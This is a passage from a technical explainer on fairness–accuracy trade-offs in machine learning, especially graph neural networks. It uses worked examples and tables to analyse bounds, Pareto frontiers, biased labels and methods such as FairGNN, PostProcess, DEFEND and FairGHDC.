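Zhao and Gordon's own experiment has the same limitation. They trained a neural network on Adult, a census dataset, to predict who earns at least $50,000 a year. The base rates are 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women, a difference of 0.197. They added an adversary that tries to guess gender from the network's internal representation, and varied the adversary's weight. The last column shows their bound applied to each result.

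| Adversary's weight | Overall error | Sum of the two error rates | ΔSP | Minimum sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.190 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.169 |

Zhao and Gordon consider these results consistent with their theory, since the errors increased as the gap shrank. But the unmodified network's error rates already summed to 0.275, above the minimum of 0.197 under exact parity, so the bound does not rule out a model with no gap and no additional errors. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 added 3.5 points of error and removed only 0.4 points of ΔSP, which looks more like the result of a badly chosen setting than a necessary trade-off.

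### The highest AUC-ROC under parity

Equal treatment lowers performance less if the accuracy axis shows AUC-ROC. Suppose two groups of ten people, again with base rates of 0.3 and 0.5, receive the same ten scores. The model's scores are then independent of group, so ΔSP is zero at every threshold.

The best arrangement ranks people perfectly within each group. If a positive person scores below a negative person from the same group, swapping their scores cannot put any pair in the wrong order, and it leaves the group's set of scores unchanged. The best arrangement is therefore:

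| Scores | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| three highest | positive | positive |
| fourth and fifth | negative | positive |
| five lowest | negative | negative |

The 8 positives and 12 negatives make 96 pairs. The only ties and errors are in the middle row, where two positives from group B have the same two scores as two negatives from group A. Of these four pairs, one is in the right order, one is in the wrong order and two are ties. Each tie counts as half, so the four count as two correct pairs, and AUC-ROC is 94/96, or about 0.979.

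The general formula follows in the same way. With n people in each group and a base-rate difference of d, the middle band contains dn positives from one group and dn negatives from the other. Half of those d²n² pairs count as wrong. The total number of pairs is (p0 + p1)n × (2 − p0 − p1)n, so

maximum AUC-ROC = 1 − d² / [ 2 (p0 + p1)(2 − p0 − p1) ]

For base rates of 0.3 and 0.5, the maximum AUC-ROC under parity at every threshold is 1 − 0.04/1.92 ≈ 0.979. Parity therefore lowers AUC-ROC by at least 2.1 points from a perfect score, compared with 10 points for accuracy. The reduction in AUC-ROC depends on the square of the base-rate difference, so it is tiny when the base rates are close. Adjusting the calculation for the group sizes on the Credit graph gives a maximum of 0.9993.

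### Perfect ranking and no gap

Most plots measure ΔSP at a single threshold, so ΔSP can be 0 without lowering AUC-ROC, even when the groups' base rates differ. Suppose a model ranks all 800 positives in the two groups of 1,000 above all 1,200 negatives, so AUC-ROC is 1, and its threshold selects the top 20% of each group. Everyone selected is a true positive and ΔSP is 0, which puts the model in the ideal corner of the plot.

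However, the model finds only 200 of the 300 positives in group A and 200 of the 500 in group B, so the true positive rates are 0.67 and 0.40 and ΔEO is about 0.27. Its accuracy is only 0.80 because it misses the other 400 positives.

A different model could reduce ΔEO to zero as well. If the threshold selects 500 people from each group, including all the positives, AUC-ROC is still 1 and accuracy is 0.90, but all the false positives are in group A.

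Neither model's scores can be calibrated probabilities. A perfect model with calibrated probabilities scores every positive 1 and every negative 0, so any threshold between 0 and 1 selects 30% of group A and 50% of group B. However, AUC-ROC does not measure calibration, so the lack of it would not make either model look worse on a plot of AUC-ROC against ΔSP.

Comparing the two groups' AUC-ROCs instead of using ΔSP would not solve the problem. As *Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (2020) explains, equal AUC-ROCs imply only that the groups' ROC curves cross somewhere, and the crossing point may not be near the lender's threshold.

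### Equal opportunity when predictions are imperfect

A perfect classifier has a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in every group. It therefore satisfies equal opportunity and equalised odds whatever the base rates, so meeting either criterion does not necessarily reduce accuracy. It can reduce accuracy when predictions are imperfect, particularly if the features are more informative about one group than the other.

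*Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Dutta, Wei and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with exam scores. In both groups, qualified people's scores are normally distributed around 4 with a standard deviation of 1. Unqualified people's scores centre on 0 in the advantaged group but on 1 in the disadvantaged group, so the exam separates qualified from unqualified people less well in the disadvantaged group. The accuracies in the table are calculated from the normal distribution, assuming that the groups are the same size and that half of each group is qualified.

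| Cut-off, disadvantaged group | Cut-off, advantaged group | ΔEO (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 95.5% |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 94.3% |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 94.8% |
| 2.32 | 2.32 | 0 | 95.1% |

The top row uses the most accurate cut-off for each group. Lowering the disadvantaged group's cut-off to 2 removes the gap but admits more unqualified people. Raising the advantaged group's cut-off to 2.5 also removes it, but only by rejecting more of that group's qualified people, which is levelling down. A cut-off of about 2.32 for everyone removes the gap with the smallest loss of accuracy, 0.4 points.

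The loss in AUC-ROC is even smaller. Ranking everyone by exam score gives an AUC-ROC of 0.990 and a ΔEO of zero at every threshold. Ranking them by their true probability of being qualified, which also takes the group into account, gives an AUC-ROC of 0.992.

Dutta and colleagues prove a more general result using Chernoff information, which measures how well the features separate positives from negatives. If the two groups have equal Chernoff information, the most accurate classifiers also satisfy a version of equal opportunity that compares approximate rather than exact error rates. Otherwise, satisfying this criterion reduces accuracy for at least one group.

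*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) uses ROC curves to find the best decisions under equalised odds. A decision-maker can reach any point on a group's curve, or between the curve and the diagonal that represents random guessing, by picking a threshold for that group and sometimes choosing at random between thresholds. Equalised odds requires a point that both groups can reach, so the point cannot be above the lower of the two curves.

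More information can reduce the trade-off between accuracy and equal treatment. Dutta and colleagues prove that an extra feature improves the separation if and only if it adds information about the label that the existing features lack. In their example, a second test with means of 1 and 2 would reduce the disadvantaged group's lowest possible error rate from 6.7% to 5.7%.

A node's neighbours can provide this kind of extra information. A GNN could have a smaller ΔEO than an MLP if the neighbours are more informative about the disadvantaged group, or a larger one if they are more informative about the advantaged group.

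### If the recorded labels are biased

All the results so far assume the labels are correct. Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) point out in *Unlocking Fairness* that researchers often blame biased labels for unfair models and then use the same labels to measure accuracy.

For example, suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, 500 of them qualified, but biased assessors recorded 200 of group A's qualified people as unqualified. The recorded base rates are then 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B, although the true rate is 0.5 in both. We can compare a model that perfectly predicts who is qualified with one that perfectly reproduces the records. Both models give each person a score of 1 or 0.

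| Model | Labels used for testing | Accuracy | AUC-ROC | ΔSP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the truth | recorded | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |
| Reproduces the records | recorded | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Predicts the truth | true | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reproduces the records | true | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

AUC-ROC and ΔSP seem to conflict when the models are scored on the recorded labels, but on the true labels the model that predicts the truth is better on both metrics. ΔEO is even more misleading here because, unlike ΔSP, it depends on the labels. The model that reproduces the recorded labels has a perfect AUC-ROC and a ΔEO of zero when scored on them, although it rejects 40% of the qualified people in group A.

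Wick and colleagues tested this idea on simulated data in which the true labels were independent of group. They trained classifiers on biased labels and measured F1 against both the biased and the true labels. The fairer classifiers sometimes scored lower than an ordinary one against the biased labels, but they scored higher against the true labels, and this advantage grew with the amount of bias.

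They also added artificial bias to COMPAS, treating its records of reoffending as the truth. The results were similar when they selected test data in which both groups had the same base rate. When they kept the original difference in base rates, enforcing fairness reduced F1 at low levels of added bias and raised it only once they had added enough.

A NeurIPS reviewer of *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) objected that all the experiments were synthetic. The reviewer also criticised the paper's new method, which penalises differences between groups on unlabelled data, for assuming that those data are fair. The meta-review recommended accepting the paper for its ideas, although the reviewers were dissatisfied with the experiments.

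*ABCFair* (2024) trained several fairness methods on the biased labels of SchoolPerformance, a dataset that also has unbiased labels, and tested them on both. Fairer models were less accurate on the biased labels but more accurate on the unbiased ones. The methods with the best trade-offs on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones, so biased labels can also reverse a comparison between methods. This evidence comes from a single dataset, and few others have both kinds of label.

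Dutta and colleagues instead assume that the labels are right but the features are distorted. They prove that for a fair classifier that loses accuracy on the observed data, there are "ideal" data on which it would be both fair and as accurate as possible. In the exam example, a cut-off of 2 would be the most accurate for the disadvantaged group if its unqualified people also had scores centred on 0. The proof shows that such data can exist, but not that they describe the real population. Dutta and colleagues note that the ideal data are not unique without further assumptions.

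The recorded data cannot confirm either argument, which is the main difficulty with both. Records with base rates of 0.3 and 0.5 look the same whether assessors wrongly rejected 200 people or the groups really differ. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) also has to assume that true but unknown labels lie behind the recorded ones. Wick and colleagues assume the groups are equal and leave practitioners to judge whether that is reasonable.

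Knowing how the labels were produced can help with that judgement. The Credit graph's label records whether a client missed a payment, which leaves less room for bias than an employer's opinion of a job candidate. The COMPAS label covers only a two-year window and, as Wick and colleagues point out, relies on the assumption that every crime is detected.

### What the population frontier depends on

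*The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017) studies the population frontier, the attainable frontier over all classifiers that use the given inputs. For each level of fairness, this frontier gives the smallest possible increase in error over the best unconstrained classifier.

For statistical parity, the best classifier predicts a positive outcome when

η(x) − c − λ ( η̄(x) − c̄ ) > 0

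Here η(x) is the probability that a person with inputs x is positive, and η̄(x) is the probability that the person belongs to group B. The constant c is the ordinary threshold, c̄ is a reference value for group membership, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose c and c̄ are both 0.5, λ is 0.2, and two people each have a 55% chance of being positive. The person with a 90% chance of belonging to group B scores 0.05 − 0.08 = −0.03 and gets a negative prediction. The person with a 10% chance of belonging to group B scores 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.13 and gets a positive prediction.

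If the classifier knows each person's group, the rule reduces to one threshold per group. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022) derives such optimal rules for several fairness criteria in a single framework. A lender may not be allowed to use them, because they treat applicants differently by group.

The accuracy lost under parity depends on how closely the label and the sensitive attribute align. In one of Menon and Williamson's examples, x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the label is positive when x is above 0, and a person belongs to group B when x is above t. If t is 0, label and group coincide, and exact parity reduces the best possible accuracy from 100% to 50%. If t is 0.5, it falls only to 83%.

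The frontier may also have a section where a stricter limit on ΔSP does not reduce accuracy. If the best unconstrained classifier has a ΔSP of 3 points, a limit of 5 points has no effect on accuracy. Below 3 points, each further reduction in ΔSP lowers accuracy by at least as much as the previous reduction of the same size, because the frontier for ΔSP is convex. A staircase drawn through tested models does not necessarily have this shape.

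A GNN's inputs include the edges. With unlimited data, a model could always ignore the edges, so adding them cannot make the population frontier worse. They can still make the most accurate model less fair, because under homophily a person's neighbours reveal more about the person's group. Dai and Wang's GCNs had a higher AUC-ROC and larger gaps than their MLPs, but this compares only one point for each kind of model. It doesn't show that the edges removed any fairer option, because the GCN's frontier might include a model that is better than the MLP on both axes.

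Menon and Williamson's frontier measures classification errors, and they leave finding the best scores for AUC-ROC to future work, so readers cannot simply draw that frontier on a plot of AUC-ROC against ΔSP.

Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, offer a way to estimate the population frontier for accuracy. It needs only each person's group and "soft label", the probability that the person is positive. The method works in three steps:

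1. It uses part of the data to estimate the group sizes and base rates, which determine a threshold for each group at a given correction strength λ.
2. It applies these thresholds to the rest of the data to estimate the error rate and the fairness gap.
3. It adjusts λ until the gap reaches the desired level, and repeats the search for other levels to trace the curve.

For statistical parity, the thresholds are ½ + λ / (2π) for one group and ½ − λ / (2π) for the other, where π is the group's share of the population. With groups of equal size and a λ of 0.1, the thresholds are 0.6 and 0.4.

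On the Adult dataset, Sharma and colleagues estimated the curve using probabilities from a logistic regression, and it had a lower error than the methods they compared it with. But the estimate is accurate only if the probabilities are, so applying it to a graph would require good estimates of each node's probability given its features and neighbourhood. The theory also assumes that people are sampled independently, whereas connected nodes usually resemble each other.

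### A frontier for one kind of model

Chai, Lu and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Pareto Frontier*, ask more narrowly how accurate a particular neural network design can be at each level of fairness. An earlier method, FACT, estimated this limit by randomly flipping a trained model's predictions and taking the best results as the frontier. Chai and colleagues found that several existing methods exceeded that frontier, so it was not a true limit.

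They find their own frontier, which does not depend on any particular intervention, by searching over four numbers, the true positive and true negative rates in each group. For each permitted gap, they take the combination with the highest accuracy. They cap overall accuracy, and accuracy within each group, at the best level that ordinary training achieves.

On Adult, COMPAS and CelebA (a dataset of celebrity photographs), the resulting frontier was almost flat for equalised odds but fell for statistical parity as the permitted gap shrank. Chai and colleagues conclude that enforcing equalised odds does not inherently reduce accuracy.

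The flat frontier is weaker evidence than it seems, because the search does not check whether any network can produce the four rates. Suppose ordinary training reaches 85% accuracy in a group with a base rate of 0.3 and 75% in a group with a base rate of 0.5. A true positive rate of 0.5 and a true negative rate of 1 in both groups would give the same accuracies and satisfy equalised odds. The frontier would show no loss of accuracy, even if no network could identify half of the positives without any false positives.

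The same reasoning applies to statistical parity. Zhao and Gordon's unmodified network on Adult had error rates of 19.5% for men and 8.0% for women. With the same error rates, a model could predict a positive outcome for 15% of each group. The accuracy caps would therefore allow exact parity with no loss of accuracy on data like these, so a fall in the frontier would need another cause.

Chai and colleagues also developed an intervention that retrains a network's last layer with a separate adjustment for each group. The table shows its results, averaged over three runs. They calculate the equalised odds gap by adding the differences in the two rates instead of taking the larger difference.

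| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy when targeting equalised odds (gap before and after) | Accuracy when targeting ΔSP (gap before and after) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 85.16% | 83.47% (20.72 → 3.11) | 83.64% (17.67 → 3.03) |
| COMPAS | 65.58% | 63.91% (38.89 → 1.04) | 64.24% (22.89 → 1.31) |
| CelebA | 82.67% | 81.53% (26.42 → 3.04) | 81.17% (18.62 → 2.93) |

Reducing the equalised odds gap lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 1.7 points, and reducing ΔSP lowered it by 1.3 to 1.5. In practice the losses were about the same, although the two frontiers have very different shapes.

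Chai and colleagues did not test GNNs. A GCN and a GIN would each need their own frontier, and an intervention such as EDITS adds a complication because it changes the graph and not just the model. Capping the frontiers at the accuracy of ordinary training may also set them too low for GNNs. EDITS often raised AUC-ROC in Merchant and Castillo's benchmark, and if an intervention can improve accuracy in the same way, a capped frontier is not an upper limit.

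## How a fairness method traces a curve

Most fairness interventions have a strength parameter, a number that sets how much a smaller gap counts relative to accurate predictions. Each value gives a different model and so a different point on the plot. Researchers vary the parameter, measure each model on test data, discard the dominated points and usually join the rest with a line.

### A penalty in the loss

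Methods that act during training usually minimise a loss of the form

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ × L_fair(θ)

where θ stands for the model's weights, L_task measures prediction errors, L_fair measures the difference between groups, and λ is the strength parameter. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary training. For the task loss, GNN classifiers commonly use cross-entropy:

L_task = − average of [ y log p̂ + (1 − y) log(1 − p̂) ]

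Here y is the true label and p̂ is the score, between 0 and 1.

ΔSP itself works poorly as L_fair. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss, but a small step rarely moves any node's score across the threshold, so ΔSP usually stays the same and doesn't show how to change the weights. Penalties therefore use smooth substitutes, such as the difference between the groups' average scores. Because training reduces the substitute rather than the ΔSP shown in the plot, a larger λ does not guarantee a smaller ΔSP.

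### The terms of FairGNN's objective

FairGNN, from Dai and Wang, has two strength parameters and three networks. The classifier turns each node into a representation h and predicts its label. The estimator guesses the sensitive attribute of nodes for which it is unknown, because the method starts with the region of only 200 Pokec-z users. The adversary guesses the sensitive attribute from h. The objective is

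min (classifier, estimator) max (adversary) of L_C + L_E + α L_R − β L_A

- L_C is the classifier's cross-entropy on the nodes with known labels.
- L_E is the estimator's cross-entropy on the nodes with a known sensitive attribute.
- L_R = | Cov(ŝ, p̂) | is the absolute covariance between the known or estimated attribute ŝ and the score. Its weight is α.
- L_A = − E[ log a(h) | ŝ = 1 ] − E[ log(1 − a(h)) | ŝ = 0 ] is the adversary's cross-entropy, where a(h) is the probability it gives to ŝ = 1. Its weight is β.

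The adversary's training lowers L_A, while the classifier's training raises it by making the two groups' representations alike. If the representations have the same distribution in both groups, the best adversary can only answer ½ every time, and L_A equals log 4, or about 1.39. (Dai and Wang define L_A with the opposite sign. Combined with the minus sign in their objective, that would train the adversary to guess wrongly.)

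The optimum of this adversarial training provably satisfies statistical parity, even with estimated sensitive attributes, if the estimator does better than random guessing and its errors are unrelated to h. The second condition is doubtful because the estimator and the classifier use the same features and edges.

The covariance term is easier to interpret because it equals π(1 − π) times the difference in the two groups' average scores, where π is one group's share of the nodes. On Pokec-z, π(1 − π) is about 0.23. With α = 100, which Dai and Wang used for a GCN, a difference of 0.1 adds about 2.3 to the loss. A classifier that scores everyone 0.5 has a classification loss L_C of only 0.69, so the penalty outweighs L_C until the difference is small.

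Dai and Wang also tried 35 combinations of the two weights on Pokec-z, using a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much each neighbour should count. They swap the names α and β in this experiment. Raising the covariance weight from 1 to 100 steadily reduced ΔSP. Raising the adversary's weight from 0.0001 to 1 reduced ΔSP at first and then increased it, which they attribute to the difficulty of training against a very strong adversary. Classification performance barely changed while the adversary's weight was at most 0.01 and the covariance weight at most 20, but it fell quickly at much higher values. The strongest settings can therefore be worse on both axes than moderate ones, so a line joining the points in order of strength can turn back on itself.

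They recommend weights of 0.001 to 0.01 for the adversary and 5 to 20 for the covariance. The weights they give for their main GAT result, 0.1 and 2 respectively, are both outside the recommended ranges. That model had an AUC-ROC of 76.5% and a ΔSP of 0.5 points, compared with 76.7% and 9.1 points for the unmodified GAT.

### What a weighted sum can miss

Adding up weighted losses is called linear scalarisation, because it turns several objectives into a single number. Wei and Niethammer point out that most fairness methods applied during training use linear scalarisation, and that it cannot find every Pareto-optimal model.

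Suppose only three models are possible, with both losses rescaled to run from 0 (best) to 1 (worst):

| Model | Task loss | Unfairness | Weighted sum, (1 − λ) × task + λ × unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | λ |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 − λ |

No model dominates another, but λ and 1 − λ cannot both be above 0.5, so A or C always has a smaller weighted sum than B, and no value of λ selects B. On a plot of the two losses, the line between A and C separates B from the ideal corner. A frontier with such a bulge is non-convex, and minimizing a weighted sum never selects the models in the bulge.

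Wei and Niethammer instead use Chebyshev scalarisation, which minimises the larger of the two weighted losses, each measured from its best possible value:

max{ (1 − λ) × (task − best task), λ × (unfairness − best unfairness) }

At λ = 0.5, this gives 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.5 for C, so B is the solution, as it is for any λ between 0.375 and 0.625. In general, every Pareto-optimal model is a solution for some choice of weights. A training run takes no more computation than with a weighted sum.

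The guarantee applies to the losses used in training, not to AUC-ROC and ΔSP on test data. Even for those losses, a solution may be only weakly Pareto optimal, and neural network training rarely finds the exact minimum. Wei and Niethammer report that their method often produced dominated models.

The experiments provide only weak evidence that Chebyshev scalarisation helps in practice. For each dataset, 1,500 networks were trained with this method, using 15 values of λ on each of 100 splits of the data, and another 1,500 were trained in the same way with an adversarial method based on a weighted sum. The table shows how many models were non-dominated.

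| Dataset | Chebyshev | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 44 | 13 |
| Adult, race | 33 | 9 |
| COMPAS, race | 89 | 27 |

The two methods also use different penalties and training schedules, and the fairness measure behind these counts is closely related to the one the Chebyshev version penalises. A direct test would use the same penalty with both kinds of scalarisation. The counts are a poor measure of quality, because a single model that dominated all the others would give a count of one.

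### Why evenly spaced weights give uneven points

On a smooth convex frontier, minimising L_task + λ L_fair selects the point where a small further reduction in L_fair would raise L_task by λ times as much. The position of the points therefore depends on how fast this ratio changes along the frontier. Many values of λ give almost the same model where the frontier bends sharply, but on a nearly straight stretch, a small change in λ can move the selected point from one end to the other.

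For example, suppose the frontier is given by unfairness = (1 − task loss)². The minimum is at a task loss of 1 − 1/(2λ), which gives:

| λ | Task loss | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.063 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 0.938 | 0.004 |

If a researcher tries every whole number from 1 to 10, eight of the ten models have a task loss between 0.83 and 0.95. The step from 1 to 2 raises the task loss by 0.25, and the step from 9 to 10 raises it by less than 0.006.

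Wei and Niethammer warn about such clumps and space their weights roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, as in the table. This helps, but many of the weights still led to nearly identical models. Choosing good weights in advance would require knowing the shape of the frontier. A gap in a published curve may therefore mean that nobody tried the right λ, or that a weighted sum cannot reach the models there.

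### Learning the weights

Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, replace the sweep with a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation contains another. The inner level trains a model to minimise a weighted sum of the groups' losses:

w(λ) = the model that minimises λ_A × loss in group A + λ_B × loss in group B

The outer level adjusts the group weights, which add up to 1, to minimize a chosen fairness metric for the resulting model. The weights balance one group's errors against the other's, rather than accuracy against fairness. The user picks the metric but sets no strength parameter, and gets one model instead of a curve.

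The frontier also differs, because its axes are the two groups' losses. A model is on the frontier if neither group's loss could fall without raising the other's. Tanji and colleagues show that ordinary fairness penalties can produce models off this frontier. They trained logistic regressions on US employment data, with gender as the sensitive attribute, and varied the penalty's weight. The resulting models were well off the frontier.

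Staying on the frontier of group losses rules out that kind of waste but limits how far a gap can shrink. Suppose one model predicts almost perfectly in both groups, with base rates of 0.3 and 0.5. That model is best for both groups, so changing the group weights has almost no effect and ΔSP stays near 20 points. A penalty on ΔSP could still reduce the gap, but the model would make more errors.

Tanji and colleagues prove that their algorithm approaches a point where small changes to the group weights no longer help, though this point may not be the best overall. The proof requires strongly convex losses, which neural networks generally do not have. Their software covers linear regression, logistic regression and support vector machines on tabular data, so the method cannot yet replace sweeps with GNNs.

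### PostProcess, step by step

Merchant and Castillo's PostProcess traces a curve from a single trained model:

1. Train a GNN as usual and predict a positive outcome for every test node whose raw score is at least 0.
2. List the members of the protected group with a negative prediction.
3. Pick a random fraction γ of them.
4. Change those predictions to positive and give the nodes a maximum score.
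5. Leave every other node alone, and average the results over 20 random draws.

AUC-ROC changes because the fourth step gives the selected nodes the maximum score, which moves them to the top of the ranking, including those whose true label is negative. If the method changed only the predictions, the ranking would stay the same and the plot would show a smaller gap at the same AUC-ROC.

In the eight-node example, suppose group B is the protected group. At a threshold of 0.5, three of its four nodes have negative predictions. Each AUC-ROC value in the table is an average over all possible random choices.

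| γ | Positive in A | Positive in B | ΔSP | AUC-ROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| 2/3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.56 |

ΔSP falls to zero and then rises because group B now has the higher rate of positive predictions. AUC-ROC falls throughout, so the model with γ = 1/3 dominates the last one. Most of the loss in AUC-ROC comes from choosing nodes at random. Changing only group B's highest-scoring negative prediction, the node at 0.4, would give the same ΔSP as γ = 1/3 and raise AUC-ROC to 1.

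The turning point has a simple formula. If the original rates of positive predictions are r_P in the protected group and r_N in the other group, then

ΔSP(γ) = | r_P + γ (1 − r_P) − r_N |

which is zero at γ = (r_N − r_P) / (1 − r_P). In the example, this is 0.5 / 0.75 = 2/3. Finding the turning point requires no true labels.

Merchant and Castillo's results for GraphSAGE on the Credit graph show what the method can do at its best:

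| Setting | AUC-ROC | ΔSP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.737 | 4.484 | 0.806 |
| PostProcess- (light) | 0.731 | 2.298 | 0.436 |
| PostProcess+ (heavy) | 0.725 | 0.218 | 0.828 |

The heavy setting reduces ΔSP by 95% and lowers AUC-ROC by 0.012. Each of the two steps lowers AUC-ROC by 0.006 and ΔSP by a little over two points. ΔEO is smallest at the light setting but rises above its original value at the heavy one, so the best γ depends on the metric.

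On this graph, ΔSP rose again past the turning point for all three GNNs. The table stops at the heavy setting, so the dominated models beyond it appear only in Merchant and Castillo's sweep.

The method can also increase discrimination with even the smallest correction tested. On Penn94, both settings raised ΔSP for every GNN compared with a γ of zero. With GCN and the heavy setting, for example, ΔSP rose from 1.858 to 2.820 points. According to the formula, this happens if the protected group already has the higher rate, or if the gap is so small that even the lowest tested γ overshoots.

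### The sweep in DEFEND

DEFEND, the detector from Chang and colleagues, has three strength parameters and works in two phases. The first phase splits each node's representation into a part that predicts the sensitive attribute and a part meant to be independent of it. One weight, α, rewards accurate prediction of the attribute from the first part, and another, γ, penalises dependence between the two parts. In the second phase, a decoder reconstructs the node's features from the independent part, and nodes with a large reconstruction error count as anomalies. A third weight, β, penalises correlation between this error and the predicted sensitive attribute.

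Chang and colleagues plotted AUC-ROC against ΔEO on the Reddit, Twitter and Credit graphs. They compared DEFEND with four detectors (DOMINANT, CoLA, CONAD and VGOD), each trained with three different fairness penalties:

- FairOD penalises the correlation between anomaly scores and group membership, and adds a term that preserves the original detector's ranking within each group.
- Correlation penalises the cosine similarity between scores and group membership.
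- HIN penalises the squared difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities, with FairOD's ranking term added.

They trained every method over a range of settings and drew the resulting frontiers. DEFEND's curves were generally closer to the ideal corner.

An experiment that removes the correlation penalty shows the other end of DEFEND's range. Setting β to 0 has the same effect, so the results are two points from a sweep of β:

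| Graph | AUC-ROC and ΔEO, β = 0 | AUC-ROC and ΔEO, tuned β |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 64.54%, 12.51 | 60.67%, 1.13 |
| Twitter | 87.58%, 15.31 | 75.59%, 0.79 |
| Credit | 67.23%, 20.96 | 55.41%, 1.57 |

The penalty nearly eliminates the gap on all three graphs, but each point of ΔEO removed lowers AUC-ROC by about 0.3 points on Reddit, 0.6 on Credit and 0.8 on Twitter. On Credit, the fairer model is only slightly better than random scoring.

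On Twitter and Credit, DEFEND without the penalty has a higher AUC-ROC than any competing method in the results tables. Part of DEFEND's advantage on the plots may therefore come from starting with a more accurate detector, rather than from losing less AUC-ROC as it reduces the gap.

Chang and colleagues also varied the parameters separately on Reddit. At a β of about 5 × 10⁻¹², ΔEO was more than 10 points lower and AUC-ROC nearly 4 points lower. Raising γ above 1 also reduced the gap, but AUC-ROC fell rapidly. The effect of a weight depends on the scale of the term it multiplies, so even a β this small can impose a strong penalty. FairGNN and DEFEND can therefore be compared only by their measured points, not by their weights of 100 and 5 × 10⁻¹².

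### FairGHDC, a sweep without gradients

*Mitigating Bias in Graph Hyperdimensional Computing* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to a classifier that isn't a neural network. Hyperdimensional computing represents each node as a very long vector, here with 4,096 entries, that encodes the node's features and those of nodes up to two steps away. Each class also has a vector, built by adding up the vectors of its training nodes. A new node gets the label of the class whose vector is most similar to its own.

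Training goes through the nodes in small batches. If a prediction is right, the node's vector is added to the vector of its class. If the prediction is wrong, the node's vector is added to the correct class and subtracted from the predicted one. FairGHDC multiplies every addition by 1 − F, where

F = α × B + β

and B measures the parity gap in the current batch. With two groups and two labels, their formula for B gives half of ΔSP. If a batch has a ΔSP of 0.2, α is 1 and β is 0.05, then F is 0.15 and the additions have 85% of their usual size. Batches with large gaps therefore influence the class vectors less.

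Liu, Chung and colleagues varied the fairness settings of FairGHDC, FairGNN, NIFTY, EDITS and FairSIN on the German, Bail, Credit, NBA and two Pokec graphs. They plotted accuracy, not AUC-ROC, against ΔSP. They conclude that FairGHDC generally has the best trade-off, that EDITS reduces ΔSP more but loses more accuracy, and that FairSIN stays accurate but reduces ΔSP less.

The differences between methods are less clear in their table, which reports each method at a single setting. FairSIN has a smaller ΔSP than FairGHDC on three of the six graphs, and the two methods differ by at most 0.8 points, usually well within the spread across runs. On the Credit graph, every method in the table is less accurate than predicting "no default" for everyone, which gives 77.9% accuracy.

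A separate sweep on Pokec-n and Credit shows which parameter matters:

| Change | ΔSP on Pokec-n | ΔSP on Credit |
|---|---|---|
| α from 0.05 to 0.5, with β = 0.001 | 5.8 → 3.5 | 5.9 → 4.8 |
| β from 0.001 to 10 | 8.8 → 7.9 | 6.8 → 5.1 |

On Pokec-n, a tenfold increase in α reduced ΔSP more than a 10,000-fold increase in β. This makes sense because α responds to the gap in each batch, while β shrinks all additions equally. Accuracy was highest at the smallest α.

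The reported ranges are inconsistent, so the sweep is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size. Liu, Chung and colleagues give a range of 0.01 to 1 for α but report the best accuracy at 0.001 and the smallest gap at 1.4. They also require F to stay below 1, but a β of 10 makes that impossible and would turn the additions into subtractions.

Each point on a curve needs a new training run, so FairGHDC's speed is a practical advantage. One FairGHDC run on Pokec-z took 180 seconds, compared with 1,874 for FairGNN. A sweep of 35 settings would take under two hours with FairGHDC and about 18 hours with FairGNN.

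### A tuned curve against a single point

Comparing one method's curve with another method's default setting favours the method with the curve. The default may suit a different dataset, since the effect of a strength parameter depends on the scale of the losses. It also gives only one trade-off, and another setting of the same method might give a better one.

Comparing a new method with only one point on an existing method's curve can miss another point that dominates the new method. On Twitter, for example, DEFEND's setting in the results table has an AUC-ROC of 75.59% and a ΔEO of 0.79 points. Suppose a new method reaches 78% and 2 points. Neither of these two models dominates the other, but Chang and colleagues' curve includes a DEFEND model with an AUC-ROC of nearly 80% and a ΔEO of about 1.5 points, which dominates the new method.

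The DEFEND paper chose its method's weights from a grid of 180 combinations (six values of α, six of γ and five of β) but ran the four basic detectors with a software library's default settings. Some of DEFEND's lead over those detectors in the paper's tables could come from this tuning. The plots are a better comparison because the competing methods' settings vary too.

Trying more settings also makes it more likely that one will score well by luck. If 15 settings are equally good and their measured AUC-ROC differs only by normally distributed noise, the best will be about 1.7 standard deviations above the average. Choosing among the checkpoints within each run makes a lucky score even more likely.

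Merchant and Castillo tuned every intervention rather than leaving any at its defaults, but they show most of them at a single setting. A milder or stronger version of NIFTY could therefore still be on the frontier, even though its point on the German graph is dominated. A fairer comparison would give each method the same number of settings, include a strength of zero, and choose the settings on validation data before measuring them on the test set.

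## How checkpoint selection and chance move a point

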